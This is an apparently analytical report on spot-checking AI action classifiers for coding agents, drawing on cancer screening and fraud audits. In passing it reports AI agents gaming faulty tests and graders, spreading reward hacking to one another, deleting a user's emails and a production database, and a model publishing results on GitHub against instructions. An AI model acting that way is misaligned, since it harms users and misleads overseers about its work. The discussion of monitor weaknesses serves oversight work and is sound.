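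Even when several people read a slide, their reading is only an opinion. *Indicators to identify cancer screening providers with suboptimal case detection* calls the quick review of cervical smears an "unverified reference test", because no tissue examination confirms its results. A person checking an agent's action can often find firmer evidence, such as whether colleagues were still using a branch that the agent deleted.

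### Planted test items

The most direct way to measure the checkers is to plant known harmful items in the sample. Castanon (2020), in *Technological advances*, reports that at least two Welsh laboratories added known positive smears to the negative ones that staff were re-examining for quality control, to test whether the staff would notice them.

Suppose the company adds two harmful examples a day to the 190 cleared actions, and checkers recognise 36 of the 60 they see in a month. They catch about 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 47% to 72%. If the same checkers find seven real misses over a year, the sample probably contained about 12.

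Planted examples for a spot check can be log entries, so nobody has to run a harmful command. They should resemble the filter's real misses, such as a force-push that the user never clearly requested. If the examples are blatant, the checkers will seem better than they are. The company has to keep the planted examples out of the count of real misses.

Planting harmful examples to measure the checkers can also change how well they perform. Two examples a day raise the share of harmful actions in the sample from about 1 in 9,500 to about 1 in 100, and people miss fewer targets when targets are less rare. Planting may therefore make the checkers more careful, but a score of 60% applies only while it continues. A company that measures its checkers for a month and then stops planting could easily overestimate what they catch afterwards.

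### Choosing which cleared items to check

If the filter gives each action a risk score, a company can check the riskier cleared actions more often and find more misses with the same number of reviews. It can still estimate the total if it knows each action's chance of selection and no action has a chance of zero. Each miss then counts as 1 divided by its chance of selection:

estimated misses = sum of (1 / chance of selection) over all the misses found

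For example, suppose 500 of the 9,500 cleared actions have scores just below the filter's threshold, and 80% of the misses are among them. The company can do 190 checks a day.

| Design | Checks among the 500 borderline actions | Checks among the other 9,000 | Average time between finds | Gives an overall miss rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Uniform | 10 | 180 | 50 days | Yes |
| Weighted | 100 | 90 | 6 days | Yes |
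| Highest risk only | 190 | 0 | 3 days | No |

In the weighted design, each borderline action has a 20% chance of selection, so a miss found there counts as five. Every other action has a 1% chance, so a miss found there counts as 100. The weighted design finds eight times as many misses as the uniform one, but it estimates the total only about as precisely as a uniform sample twice the size would. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 9,000 lower-scoring actions, where finding one more or one fewer miss changes the estimated total by 100.

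The gain from weighted sampling depends on how well the scores predict harm. If the misses were spread evenly across the cleared actions, weighted sampling would give a less precise estimate than uniform sampling.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) compared such designs on six datasets in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* and found both gains and losses. Their own design divides the items into groups, takes a proportionate number from each, and favours items within a group that the model is more likely to have got wrong. On images of handwritten digits, where the model was wrong 1% of the time, 100 labels chosen this way gave an estimate about as precise as 900 random ones. On a small breast cancer dataset, favouring likely errors without grouping the items was slightly worse than random sampling. Adding the groups made it about 1.65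 times as efficient as random sampling.

A company can also check severe actions more often, whatever their scores. It should then report the miss rate for severe actions separately, because a few wrongly approved deletions would hardly change an overall rate based mostly on file edits.

Reviewing only the highest-risk items finds misses fastest if the ranking is good. Arslan (2026), in *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias*, simulated AI agents that allocated hospital beds and others that audited those decisions for bias. When the auditors had too little capacity and took cases in order of arrival, they reviewed 65.6% of the biased decisions. Taking the riskiest cases first raised this to 91.7% with the same capacity. The share of biased decisions they caught rose from 56.2% to 79.2%, but this increase wasn't statistically significant.

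However, a company that checks only the top of such a ranking learns nothing about the actions below the cut-off. In the example, nobody would see the other 9,310 cleared actions, so if the agents began doing harm that the filter scores as safe, the checks would never find it. A company that wants to find harmful actions early and also estimate the filter's miss rate can divide its checks between the highest-risk actions and a random sample of the rest.

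*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) uses random checks to adjust the filter's threshold. People review every decision whose confidence score is below the threshold, and each of the others with a small fixed probability, such as 2%. At 2%, an error found in a random check counts as 50 errors, so it raises the threshold a lot and more decisions get reviewed. An error found in ordinary review lowers the threshold slightly. Over time, the share of errors that escape review settles near a target the operator has chosen.

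The method's guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the scores, but it is weak when errors are rare. With a 2% checking probability, the expected number of errors that escape can exceed the target by more than 50, however long the method runs. That excess hardly matters for a system that makes thousands of errors, but for a company that tolerates one miss a month, it is more than four years' worth. Gibbs and colleagues tested the method on data in which at least a fifth of the AI responses were unsafe, and they assumed that the human reviewer is always right.

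### Re-check rules in use

US federal regulations (eCFR) require laboratories to re-examine at least 10% of the cervical smear cases that their staff have read as negative. The laboratory must choose the cases at random and include some from patients with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer. It must finish the review before reporting those patients' results, so the review can prevent harm as well as measure it. For automated screening devices, the laboratory must follow the manufacturer's instructions.

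The 10% rule gives weak evidence about a small laboratory. If a laboratory reads 5,000 smears as negative in a year and 1 in 1,000 is a miss, it will re-examine 500, and the chance that these include at least one miss is 39%. If the second examination catches only 30% of misses, as in the studies that Renshaw and colleagues cite, the chance of finding one falls to 14%.

The US rule also requires laboratories to review all of a patient's available negative smears from the previous five years when that patient has cancer or a high-grade precancerous change. This finds misses much more efficiently than random sampling. The Polish audit identified 613 negative results that preceded a diagnosis of invasive cervical cancer, or 2.1 per 10,000 negative smears. At that rate, a laboratory would have to re-examine about 14,300 randomly chosen negative smears for a 95% chance of including at least one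 such result. After an incident, a company can likewise search its logs for similar actions that were cleared, but this finds only the kinds of harm that somebody has already noticed.

Laboratories in Wales instead gave every negative smear a second look of about 60 seconds, because evidence suggested that this was as good at preventing misses as re-examining 10% at normal speed. Re-examining 10% of the smears can catch at most 10% of the misses, so a quick look at every smear will catch more if staff spot even 15% of the misses. After Wales introduced machine clearance in 2012, staff had to check only about 20% of the smears that the machine had cleared before reporting them as negative.

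Some programmes check a fixed number of items. *Impact of randomized blinded rechecking program* describes Uganda's yearly sample of 40 tuberculosis slides per laboratory. If all 40 results are correct, the laboratory's error rate could still be as high as about 7%. *Microscopy Quality Control in Médecins Sans Frontières Programs in Resource-Limited Settings* sets the number at ten slides a month for each test at each site, usually five weakly positive and five negative, because a small check done well is better than a large one done badly. Five negative slides a month is 60 a year, and if all 60 were correct, that would rule out a false omission rate above about 5%. These samples are large enough to identify a laboratory that needs training, but far too small to check a filter that misses 1 item in 9,500.

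The tuberculosis programmes also control who chooses the sample. Under the Stop TB Partnership procedure, laboratories keep every slide, and a visiting supervisor selects some at random. In Uganda, the supervisor chooses from the laboratory's register instead of the slide box, so the sample can include slides missing from the box. The equivalent for a filter is a complete log of cleared actions, from which somebody other than the filter's developers draws the sample.

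Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose random checks on people who supervise AI-written research. Independent auditors would ask the responsible researchers to explain a piece of work without help from AI, and development of that work would pause if they couldn't. The paper gives the number of audits needed to find at least one failure.

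| Share of work that would fail | For a 50% chance | For 90% | For 99% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

These numbers come from the spot-check formula. They are small because the proposal is meant to detect a widespread loss of understanding, not a rare mistake. At a false omission rate of 1 in 9,500, auditors would need about 21,900 checks instead of 45 to have a 90% chance of finding a miss. Bodkin and colleagues assume that auditors choose work at random and that failures are independent. When failures are less common, they advise auditors to choose work by signs of risk but to keep some audits random to track trends.

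### Harm that sampling cannot prevent

A company usually spot-checks an agent's actions after they have run, so a spot-check can't prevent an agent from deleting a database. A 2% sample also leaves 98% of the misses unseen. Reid and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when an agent fails. Finding a miss can still limit further damage if the company then corrects the filter or restores the data while a backup exists.

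Holding the sampled actions until a person has checked them, as American laboratories do with smears, would prevent some of the harm, but at most 2% of it with a 2% sample. The agents would also have to wait for a person 190 times a day.

For very rare and severe actions, spot checks can't show that the filter is safe. In the earlier example, the filter should clear a database deletion only if its chance of being harmful is below 1 in 100,000. Showing that cleared deletions meet this standard would take about 300,000 random checks that find no harmful deletions. If the company's agents delete 100 databases a month, they will need 250 years to make that many deletions.

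The company should therefore have a person review every deletion before it runs, which would cost $100 a month at $1 per review. If agents have no good reason to delete anything, the company should block the action instead. With only about three deletions a day, the reviewer also has time to check whether a backup exists.

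## When the evidence for a filter goes out of date

Tests and spot checks measure how a filter performed on past items. The filter may do worse today because the items have changed, for example if developers have started using agents for database work. Harm may have become more common, which raises the number of misses even if the filter's sensitivity stays the same. The company may have updated the filter, or the agent whose actions it checks. Some recent misses may be uncounted because they haven't caused visible harm yet.

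Banks have this last problem with fraud, because they may not learn that a payment was fraudulent until the customer disputes it. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) sets out a procedure for deciding when a bank has enough recent evidence to let software approve payments that no analyst has read.

### Deng's procedure

A model gives each payment a fraud score. Software can approve payments with low scores and block those with high scores, while analysts review the rest. The bank limits the share of automatically approved payments that may turn out to be fraudulent, which is a limit on the false omission rate. In each period, the bank then follows these steps:

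1. It selects payments for audit at random, giving each the same chance whatever its score.
2. It uses only audits whose true outcome has had time to arrive. If outcomes take three days, yesterday's audits don't count yet.
3. For each possible approval threshold, it counts the audited payments below the threshold and the frauds among them, and works out the average age of those audits. It decides how far back to look before seeing the results, so nobody can pick the months with the fewest frauds.
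4. It calculates the highest plausible fraud rate from the audits and adds an allowance for how much the rate may have risen since.
5. It lets the software approve payments only if the total is within the limit, using the highest threshold that passes.
6. It sends everything else to analysts, apart from payments that pass a similar test for automatic blocking.

The test for each threshold is therefore:

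highest plausible past rate + (largest rise per month × average age in months) ≤ limit

Deng proves that no procedure can guarantee today's fraud rate without some assumption about how fraud changes over time. Suppose the software approves 1,000 payments this morning and their outcomes will take three days to arrive. All 1,000 could be honest or all could be fraudulent, and the bank's records this morning would look the same, so any procedure that approves the payments in the first case will also approve them in the second. Auditing more old payments can't distinguish the two cases. The bank has to assume a limit on how fast the fraud rate can rise, and the guarantee holds only if that assumption is right.

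The bank can't set this limit from the scores, because the fraud rate can rise while the scores look the same. Past outcomes may not help much either. When Deng tried to estimate the largest rise from the earlier part of each of three datasets, the data were so sparse that the typical upper estimates were 8 to 16 times the whole fraud limit. The bank therefore has to choose the allowance as a matter of policy.

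Too small an allowance is dangerous. Deng simulated cases in which the true fraud rate was slightly above the limit. The procedure wrongly authorised automatic approval at most 4% of the time with the correct allowance, but up to 61% of the time with half that allowance. An allowance 50% too large almost eliminated these errors, but the procedure then authorised only 1.2% of the safe cases, compared with 29.5% with the correct allowance.

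### Why older evidence requires more checks

Suppose a company sets a limit of 1% on its filter's false omission rate and its checks find no harmful items. If the evidence is fresh, 299 checks are enough to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below the limit. If the evidence is two months old and the rate may rise by 0.2 percentage points a month, it may have risen by 0.4 points since the checks. The checks then have to show that the past rate was below 0.6%, which takes 498 checks.

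| Average age of the checks | Allowance for change | Past rate to rule out | Clean checks needed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fresh | 0 | 1.0% | 299 |
| 1 month | 0.2 points | 0.8% | 373 |
| 2 months | 0.4 points | 0.6% | 498 |
| 3 months | 0.6 points | 0.4% | 748 |
| 4 months | 0.8 points | 0.2% | 1,497 |
| 5 months | 1.0 point | 0% | No number is enough |

These numbers apply to a single threshold tested once. The more thresholds a bank tests, the more likely it is that an unsafe one will pass by luck, so Deng requires stronger evidence for each. With 40 approval thresholds, the first round of tests would need 784 clean checks if the checks were fresh and 1,309 if they were two months old, and later rounds would need more.

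A company that checks few items can combine several months of results, but this makes the evidence older. Suppose it makes 300 checks a month, all clean, and outcomes take a month to arrive. The possible rise is still 0.2 points a month.

| Months combined | Checks | Average age | Highest plausible past rate | Allowance | Total |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 300 | 1 month | 0.99% | 0.20% | 1.19% |
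| 3 | 900 | 2 months | 0.33% | 0.40% | 0.73% |
| 6 | 1,800 | 3.5 months | 0.17% | 0.70% | 0.87% |
| 8 | 2,400 | 4.5 months | 0.12% | 0.90% | 1.02% |

One month gives too few checks to meet the 1% limit, and eight months of checks are too old on average. Three months gives the lowest total.

This is a serious problem when harm is rare. The company whose agents propose 10,000 actions a day needs five months of checks that find no misses, at 190 a day, to rule out more than one miss a day. By then, the average check is two and a half months old. If the number of daily misses could rise by 0.4 each month, the allowance for that rise would be one miss a day, which is the whole limit. Checking for longer would increase the allowance, so the company would have to check more actions each day.

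### Audits also use up reviewers' time

Every audit of an automatically approved payment adds to the evidence but takes an analyst's time. Deng measured this trade-off on a public dataset of online payments, with a fraud limit of 2% and outcomes that arrived after three days.

| Share of payments audited | Share that people reviewed in total |
|---:|---:|
| 5% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 29.5% |
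| 30% | 37.6% |

Auditing 5% of payments produced too little evidence, so the software could approve fewer of them. At 20% and 30%, the audits took more time than the extra evidence saved. The best rate will differ in other settings. Deng simulated the audits and the delays using old transactions, so the results don't show how much work real analysts would save.

In the same dataset, the software handled 84.4% of payments when Deng assumed that the fraud rate couldn't rise. That share fell to 53.0% when Deng assumed the rate could rise by up to 0.02 percentage points a day, and to 5.4% at 0.05 points a day. At 0.1 points a day, analysts had to review every payment.

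The allowance can determine whether a threshold passes. On one day, the bank had 6,643 usable audits, on average 15 days old, and 85 of them had found fraud. The highest plausible fraud rate was 1.906%, just under the limit, so the software approved 2,777 payments. Analysts reviewed the other 490 and audited 308 of the approved ones. The fraud rate among the approved payments later turned out to be 1.48%. But the 1.906% figure included no allowance for change. An allowance of 0.2 percentage points a month would have raised it to about 2.01%, and the threshold would have failed.

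### Google's mammography software in London

A filter's threshold can go out of date even if the filter still ranks items well. Kelly and colleagues ran Google's mammography software alongside normal screening at 12 London sites in two NHS services from November 2023 to February 2024, without letting its results affect the women's care. They had set the thresholds using images from 2016, and after about two weeks they had to reset them because the software was recommending too many recalls.

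| Share of women recalled | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Software, original threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First human reader, same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| Software, new threshold | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| First human reader, same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The software separated cancers from normal images as well as before, with an AUC of 0.98 in both the old and new data, but its threshold no longer fitted. Newer X-ray machines were probably one reason. In the older records, the software had recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic model, compared with 6.3% on an older one. The new threshold didn't fully solve the problem. The researchers wanted the software's recall rate to be at most two percentage points above the first reader's, but at the second service the gap was 5.3 points.

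Equipment changes often. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) collected data on 498 British mammography machines and found two to seven software versions in use for each model. It also cites a study in which an AI tool began recalling about four times as many women after an image-processing upgrade whose effect on the images people could hardly see.

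Google's software recalled too many people, an error that staff notice quickly because their workload rises. If a filter's scores drift downwards, it clears more items and the workload falls, which may look like an improvement. Kelly and colleagues used the recall rate as a stand-in for accuracy because later cancer diagnoses weren't yet available. The live test included only 73 cancers found at screening, too few to reveal a modest fall in sensitivity. An operator should therefore investigate an unexplained drop in the share of items kept for human review as urgently as a rise.

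### Adjusting a filter to a lower prevalence

Correcting a filter for a change in prevalence can also create misses. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, trained a model on one group of lung cancer patients to predict whether a patient would die within 24 months. They then applied it to another group with a lower death rate, in which 28 of 123 patients died within that time.

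The filter used conformal prediction, which lists possible outcomes for each patient. It uses past cases to set thresholds so that the list includes the true outcome for a chosen share of patients, here 90%. The filter cleared a patient only if survival was the sole outcome on the list. Li and colleagues then shifted the model's scores to match the death rate in the new group.

| | Patients sent to human review | Share of the patients who died that the filter cleared |
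|---|---:|---:|
| Before the correction | 100% | 0% |
| After the correction | 42.5% | 39.0% |
| Separate thresholds for deaths and survivors | 95.6% | 1.7% |

The correction cut the workload by more than half, but only by clearing many of the patients who died. The usual measure of reliability, the share of patients whose list included the true outcome, hardly changed, going from 91.7% before the correction to 91.0% after it. Most patients survived, so the filter could reach 90% overall while getting many of the deaths wrong. Li and colleagues calculate that at this prevalence, the 90% target guarantees a correct list for only 56% of patients who die. When no more than 10% of items are harmful, a filter can meet the target even if it gets every harmful item wrong.

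Using separate thresholds for deaths and survivors prevented most of the misses, but mainly by sending almost everyone to review. The method needed at least nine deaths to set a useful threshold for deaths, and the 31 patients set aside to set thresholds included only about seven on average. The study is small, and the correction made almost no difference with a second model, so the study shows how this failure can happen but not how often it does. After adjusting a filter for prevalence, an operator should measure again how many harmful cases it misses before relying on the lower workload.

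### New versions

A new version of a medical filter can do better overall but worse on some cases, as happened with the update to auto mode's classifier. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran two versions of Transpara on the same 117,709 Norwegian mammograms. The table covers mammograms scored 1 to 7, the range the software cleared in the Córdoba trial.

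| | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mammograms scored 1 to 7 | 80,136 | 80,483 |
| Cancers that radiologists found at screening | 32 | 10 |
| Interval cancers | 61 | 67 |

The new version would have cleared far fewer of the cancers that radiologists found. It would have cleared six more interval cancers, but that difference could be due to chance. Of the 737 cancers found at screening, 58 rose to the highest score, 10, while 11 dropped from 10 to a lower score. For three of those 11, both radiologists had rated the suspicion of cancer as at least intermediate.

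*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, proposes measuring how often two versions make different decisions about the same items. In the Norwegian data, 69 of 737 cancers (9.4%) received the highest score from one version but not the other, although the total with that score rose by only 47. A changed decision may be an improvement, but the measure shows developers which cases to inspect. The framework recommends testing each update on a fixed set of cases and on a fresh set that reflects new conditions.

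A fixed set gives quick results because its outcomes are already known, whereas outcomes from live breast screening can take years. *Monitoring AI Software Updates in Mammography* describes a study in which Taib and colleagues compared two versions of Lunit's software on 600 British test cases and found no significant difference. But a fixed set can't show whether the cases in current use have changed, so the fresh set is also needed.

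Updating the agent can break a filter even if the filter itself hasn't changed. Some filters use a language model's internal representations, the numbers the model computes from a text. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, trained such a classifier to detect toxic comments, then slightly altered the numbers to imitate a model update. The classifier's AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. But its average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%, and it made 72% of its errors with more than 80% confidence. An operator who monitored only confidence could easily have missed the failure.

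Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining this kind of classifier whenever the underlying model changes. However, they used artificial noise rather than real updates, and acknowledge that the effects may differ. A classifier that reads the text of commands, as auto mode's does, doesn't have this weakness. It still needs retesting when the agent changes, because the new agent may make different mistakes.

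Published results for action classifiers can go out of date within weeks. Trajectory Labs tested a version of Auto-review in July 2026, and OpenAI had replaced that version by the time Anthropic published the results on 7 August.

US medical device manufacturers can handle frequent updates by getting planned changes approved in advance, a process explained in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the manufacturer has to specify how it will validate each change and then follow the plan exactly, and changes outside the plan may need a new submission. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports that most manufacturers of AI devices don't use these plans.

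### When to suspend a filter

An operator should decide what will trigger a suspension before problems appear, when there is less pressure to keep the filter running. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review of AI in pathology, recommends setting warning and stop thresholds in advance. It also recommends assessing every change to scanners, software or models, repeating the validation where necessary, and having a plan to undo each update. For a company with coding agents, the rules could look like this:

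| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| New model, instructions or threshold for the filter | Test it on known harmful actions and run it silently before it clears anything |
| New model or tools for the agent, or a new kind of work | Repeat the validation, and have people review the affected actions until it is complete |
| Unexplained change in the share of actions retained | Investigate, and suspend the filter if the cause remains unknown |
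| Checks too old to keep the estimated rate within the limit | Return the actions to human review until there are enough new checks |
| Too many misses in spot checks | Suspend the filter |
| One very severe miss | Suspend clearance for that type of action immediately |

The company should also monitor how many actions reach the filter. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 of its own imaging tools, all of which keep a person involved. The clinic gets an alert when a new scanner model appears or a measurement falls outside its previous range, and it reviews each tool every year. Weekly counts showed that two tools had stopped receiving images, one because somebody had changed the description attached to a type of scan. A similar fault could keep some actions from reaching an action classifier without anyone noticing.

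Spot checks alone are slow to detect a gradual decline in a filter's performance. Suppose the company does 190 spot checks a day and suspends its filter if they find three or more misses in a 30-day month. Suppose also that the checkers recognise every miss they see.

| True misses per day | Expected finds in a month | Chance of suspension that month |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 (normal) | 0.6 | 2% |
| 2 | 1.2 | 12% |
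| 5 | 3 | 58% |
| 10 | 6 | 94% |

The rule would probably catch a complete failure within a month, but it would take about eight months on average to catch a doubling of misses. The company should therefore repeat its tests after each known change instead of waiting for spot checks to reveal a problem. Claude Code's automatic return to manual approval, which counts only blocks, can't replace these rules.

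Suspending the filter also requires enough reviewers to take over its work. The company normally reviews 690 actions a day, including spot checks, and would have to review 10,000. In one of Deng's simulations, on card payments, analysts reviewed 46% of payments on average but had to review all of them in at least 5% of hours. If the company doesn't have enough reviewers, it can restore an earlier version of the filter for which the evidence is still current, or pause the agents' riskier work. Otherwise, its reviewers may start approving actions without reading them.

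## Where patients and AI agents differ

The formulas for misses and spot checks work for both mammograms and shell commands, provided that harmful items arise independently and don't react to the filter. Tumours nearly meet these conditions, but AI agents often don't. The two settings also differ in how soon a miss does harm and who suffers it.

| | Breast screening | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
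| Item judged | All the images from one woman's visit | One proposed action, such as a shell command |
| Prevalence | About 0.6% to 0.8% of exams | Usually unknown (0.1% in the running example) |
| Reference standard | Tissue examination, or at least a year of follow-up | A person's judgement of what the action did and whether the user had agreed to it |
| Time until harm | Months or years | Often seconds |
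| Chance of later correction | Symptoms or the next screening may reveal the cancer | Very high for an edit under version control, none for a deleted database without a backup |
| Who approves the filter | A medical regulator, and often a national screening body | The developer releases it, and a company or user decides whether to use it |
| Who bears the loss | The patient | The user or company, and sometimes outsiders |

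### Time, correction and loss

If the filter clears a woman who has cancer, her next screening may still find it, because the tumour has usually grown by then and is easier to see. But she could die because of the delay.

A wrongly approved command can do its damage before anyone reads the log. Reid and colleagues mention one agent that deleted its user's emails and another that deleted a live production database. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, warns that even an automated monitor may flag an action only after it is complete.

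Published information is especially hard to take back. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was told to post its results only on the company's Slack but also published them on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but others working on the same public benchmark had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

In screening, the programme benefits from saving radiologists' time but missed cases harm patients, so there is a strong case for an outside regulator. A company that filters its agents' actions usually gets the savings and also bears the harm from misses, which gives it a reason to apply the cost rule honestly. That reason weakens when the harm falls on outsiders, such as customers whose data an agent leaks. The company should count their losses when it estimates the size of the harm.

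### Failures that spread between agents

Software can miss several cancers for the same reason, such as a new X-ray machine that shifts its scores, but missing one woman's cancer doesn't cause cancer in another.

Agents can copy each other's behaviour. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code couldn't pass. The instructions forbade cheating, so an honest agent had to fail the test or report it. Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. When a shared record showed that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

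In one experiment, cheating spread among AI agents even though an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of 172 agents, 59 cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, and that cheat was nearly always labelled as rejected. Harmful attempts could therefore become more common even with a filter whose sensitivity is above 99%, if other agents can read the attempts it blocks.

Vaid also planted one cheating agent in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Warnings from honest agents kept the share at 12%.

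A company can't assume that its own agents would behave this way. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. None of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem.

A similar failure happened without a planted cheat in a DeepMind study quoted in Import AI's *DeepMind’s cheating math agents; populist AI policies; and Forethought theorizes a nightwatchman* (2026). A group of 100 agents worked on 71 open mathematical problems and correctly solved 37 in the first 57 minutes. Then one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader, and within 27 minutes the grader had accepted false solutions to the other 34. People could have checked all of the first 37 solutions without finding anything wrong.

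It is less clear how strongly bad behaviour spreads outside experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that seem to have picked up bad behaviour from a message board. But it cautions that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

Agents can also fail together without interacting. If a hundred agents run on one model and it misinterprets an ambiguous sentence in the company's instructions, all hundred may delete the wrong files on the same morning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a fault in one model can affect every application that depends on that model.

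For an insurer, such a fault could mean claims from many customers at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that the risk may be smaller than it looks because AI companies maintain several model families with different weaknesses, and most application developers keep a backup from another provider. A backup helps when a model stops working, but not when the model keeps running and nobody notices it approving the wrong actions.

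### What clustered misses do to a spot check

Suppose the company's filter clears one harmful action a day on average, and people spot-check 2% of the 9,500 cleared actions. The filter may miss one harmful action each day, or it may miss none on most days and 100 on about one day in every hundred, when a mistake spreads among the agents.

| | One miss every day | Bursts of 100 misses |
|---|---:|---:|
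| Average misses per day | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that a month of checks finds nothing | 55% | 77% |
| Chance that a year of checks finds nothing | under 0.1% | 4% |
| Highest average that a clean month can rule out | 5 a day | 11 a day |

A month with no detected misses is therefore weaker evidence if misses come in bursts. The filter keeps nine harmful actions a day for human review, so after such a month its sensitivity could be as low as 45%, compared with 64% if misses are independent.

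The spot check still works well on the day of a burst, when 190 checks have an 87% chance of finding at least one of the 100 misses. But checks on quiet days provide almost no information about how often bursts happen.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula for how much the average of correlated quantities varies. It implies that a sample of correlated checks is worth fewer independent ones:

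equivalent independent checks = checks / (1 + (checks − 1) × correlation)

In the burst example, the correlation between two actions cleared on the same day is only about 0.01. Yet that day's 190 checks provide only as much information about the filter's long-run miss rate as about 64 independent checks would. Even checking all 9,500 actions cleared that day would provide only as much as about 95 independent checks.

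The company should therefore spread its checks over many days and count incidents as well as actions. If the seven misses found in a year of checks came from only three incidents, the plausible range would be roughly 0.2 to 2.8 misses a day, instead of 0.4 to 2.

### Filters that share the agent's blind spots

The filter may fail on the same actions as the agent. Auto mode uses a Claude model to check a Claude agent, and Codex uses one OpenAI model to check another. If the agent wrongly takes "clean up the PR" as permission to force-push, a filter with similar training may make the same mistake.

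People with similar training also make similar mistakes. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have with independent errors. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by coding agents and also found that many failed on the same inputs.

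Using a filter from another company may help less than expected. Reid and colleagues cite *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of more than 350 models. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. This was more common between models with shared characteristics, but also between more accurate models, so the problem may grow as models improve.

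A vote among several models doesn't necessarily solve it either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often went to a wrong answer that many models shared. These were exam questions, so the percentages don't apply to harmful commands. In their launch results, Anthropic and OpenAI didn't compare their classifiers with filters from other model families, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

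A filter's rating can also depend on how it receives the action. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested 10 models in *Self-Attribution Bias* and found that the models often rated an action as safer when it appeared in the conversation as their own earlier output than when it appeared in a fresh context. In one setting, this made a model five times more likely to approve code that followed a hostile instruction. Telling the model that it had written the code did not by itself cause the bias.

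Auto mode and Auto-review both make the decision in a separate call to the model, which should avoid much of this problem. A developer who asks an agent to check its own work in the same conversation should test it under that condition. Khullar and colleagues found little or no bias when models judged prepared examples from elsewhere, so a test on such examples can make the filter look better than it is.

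Giving filters different information can be more useful than adding more filters. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, tested twelve small models that checked payments against three separate records. A rule that required approval from models reading at least two different records was as safe as the best vote-counting rule, but blocked only 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4%. The models still failed a stricter worst-case test, which the system passed only when it included a simple program that compared the records field by field.

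Claude Code's check for uncommitted work does something similar for coding agents. A company could also check whether a backup exists before the filter judges a deletion.

### Harm spread over many actions

A radiologist judges all the images from one visit together, and often compares them with earlier ones. An action classifier decides on one action at a time, even if it can see the earlier ones, and some harm comes only from several actions combined.

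Suppose an agent has a vague instruction to save storage space and deletes one of 30 old backups each day. The first 29 deletions do no harm, because at least one backup remains. The thirtieth removes the last backup, but the command looks the same as the others. A spot check of 2% of actions has a 45% chance of including at least one of the 30 deletions, and the checker would probably call that deletion harmless.

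Many individually reasonable actions can combine to cause harm without any single step being decisive, which Reid and colleagues call "diffuse causation." This also makes tests harder to label. *DreamGuard* (2026) sought to mark the first hazardous step in each unsafe run. Where reliable labels didn't exist, a model suggested a step, two people reviewed it independently, and the researchers resolved any disagreements. They still couldn't reliably identify the step in some runs, so they left those runs out of the timing results.

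Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHazard*, built 2,653 test tasks in which each step looks legitimate but the whole sequence is harmful. Small open safety classifiers flagged fewer than 5% of the tasks when given only the first step, and still only 15% to 27% when given all the steps.

OpenAI reached a similar conclusion after using a long-running model internally. It found that each step could look acceptable even when the sequence led to something a user wouldn't approve. It paused access and added a monitor that reviews the whole session as it runs and can stop it. By September 2026, OpenAI was monitoring full sessions throughout its internal development and deployment of GPT-6 Astra and similar models.

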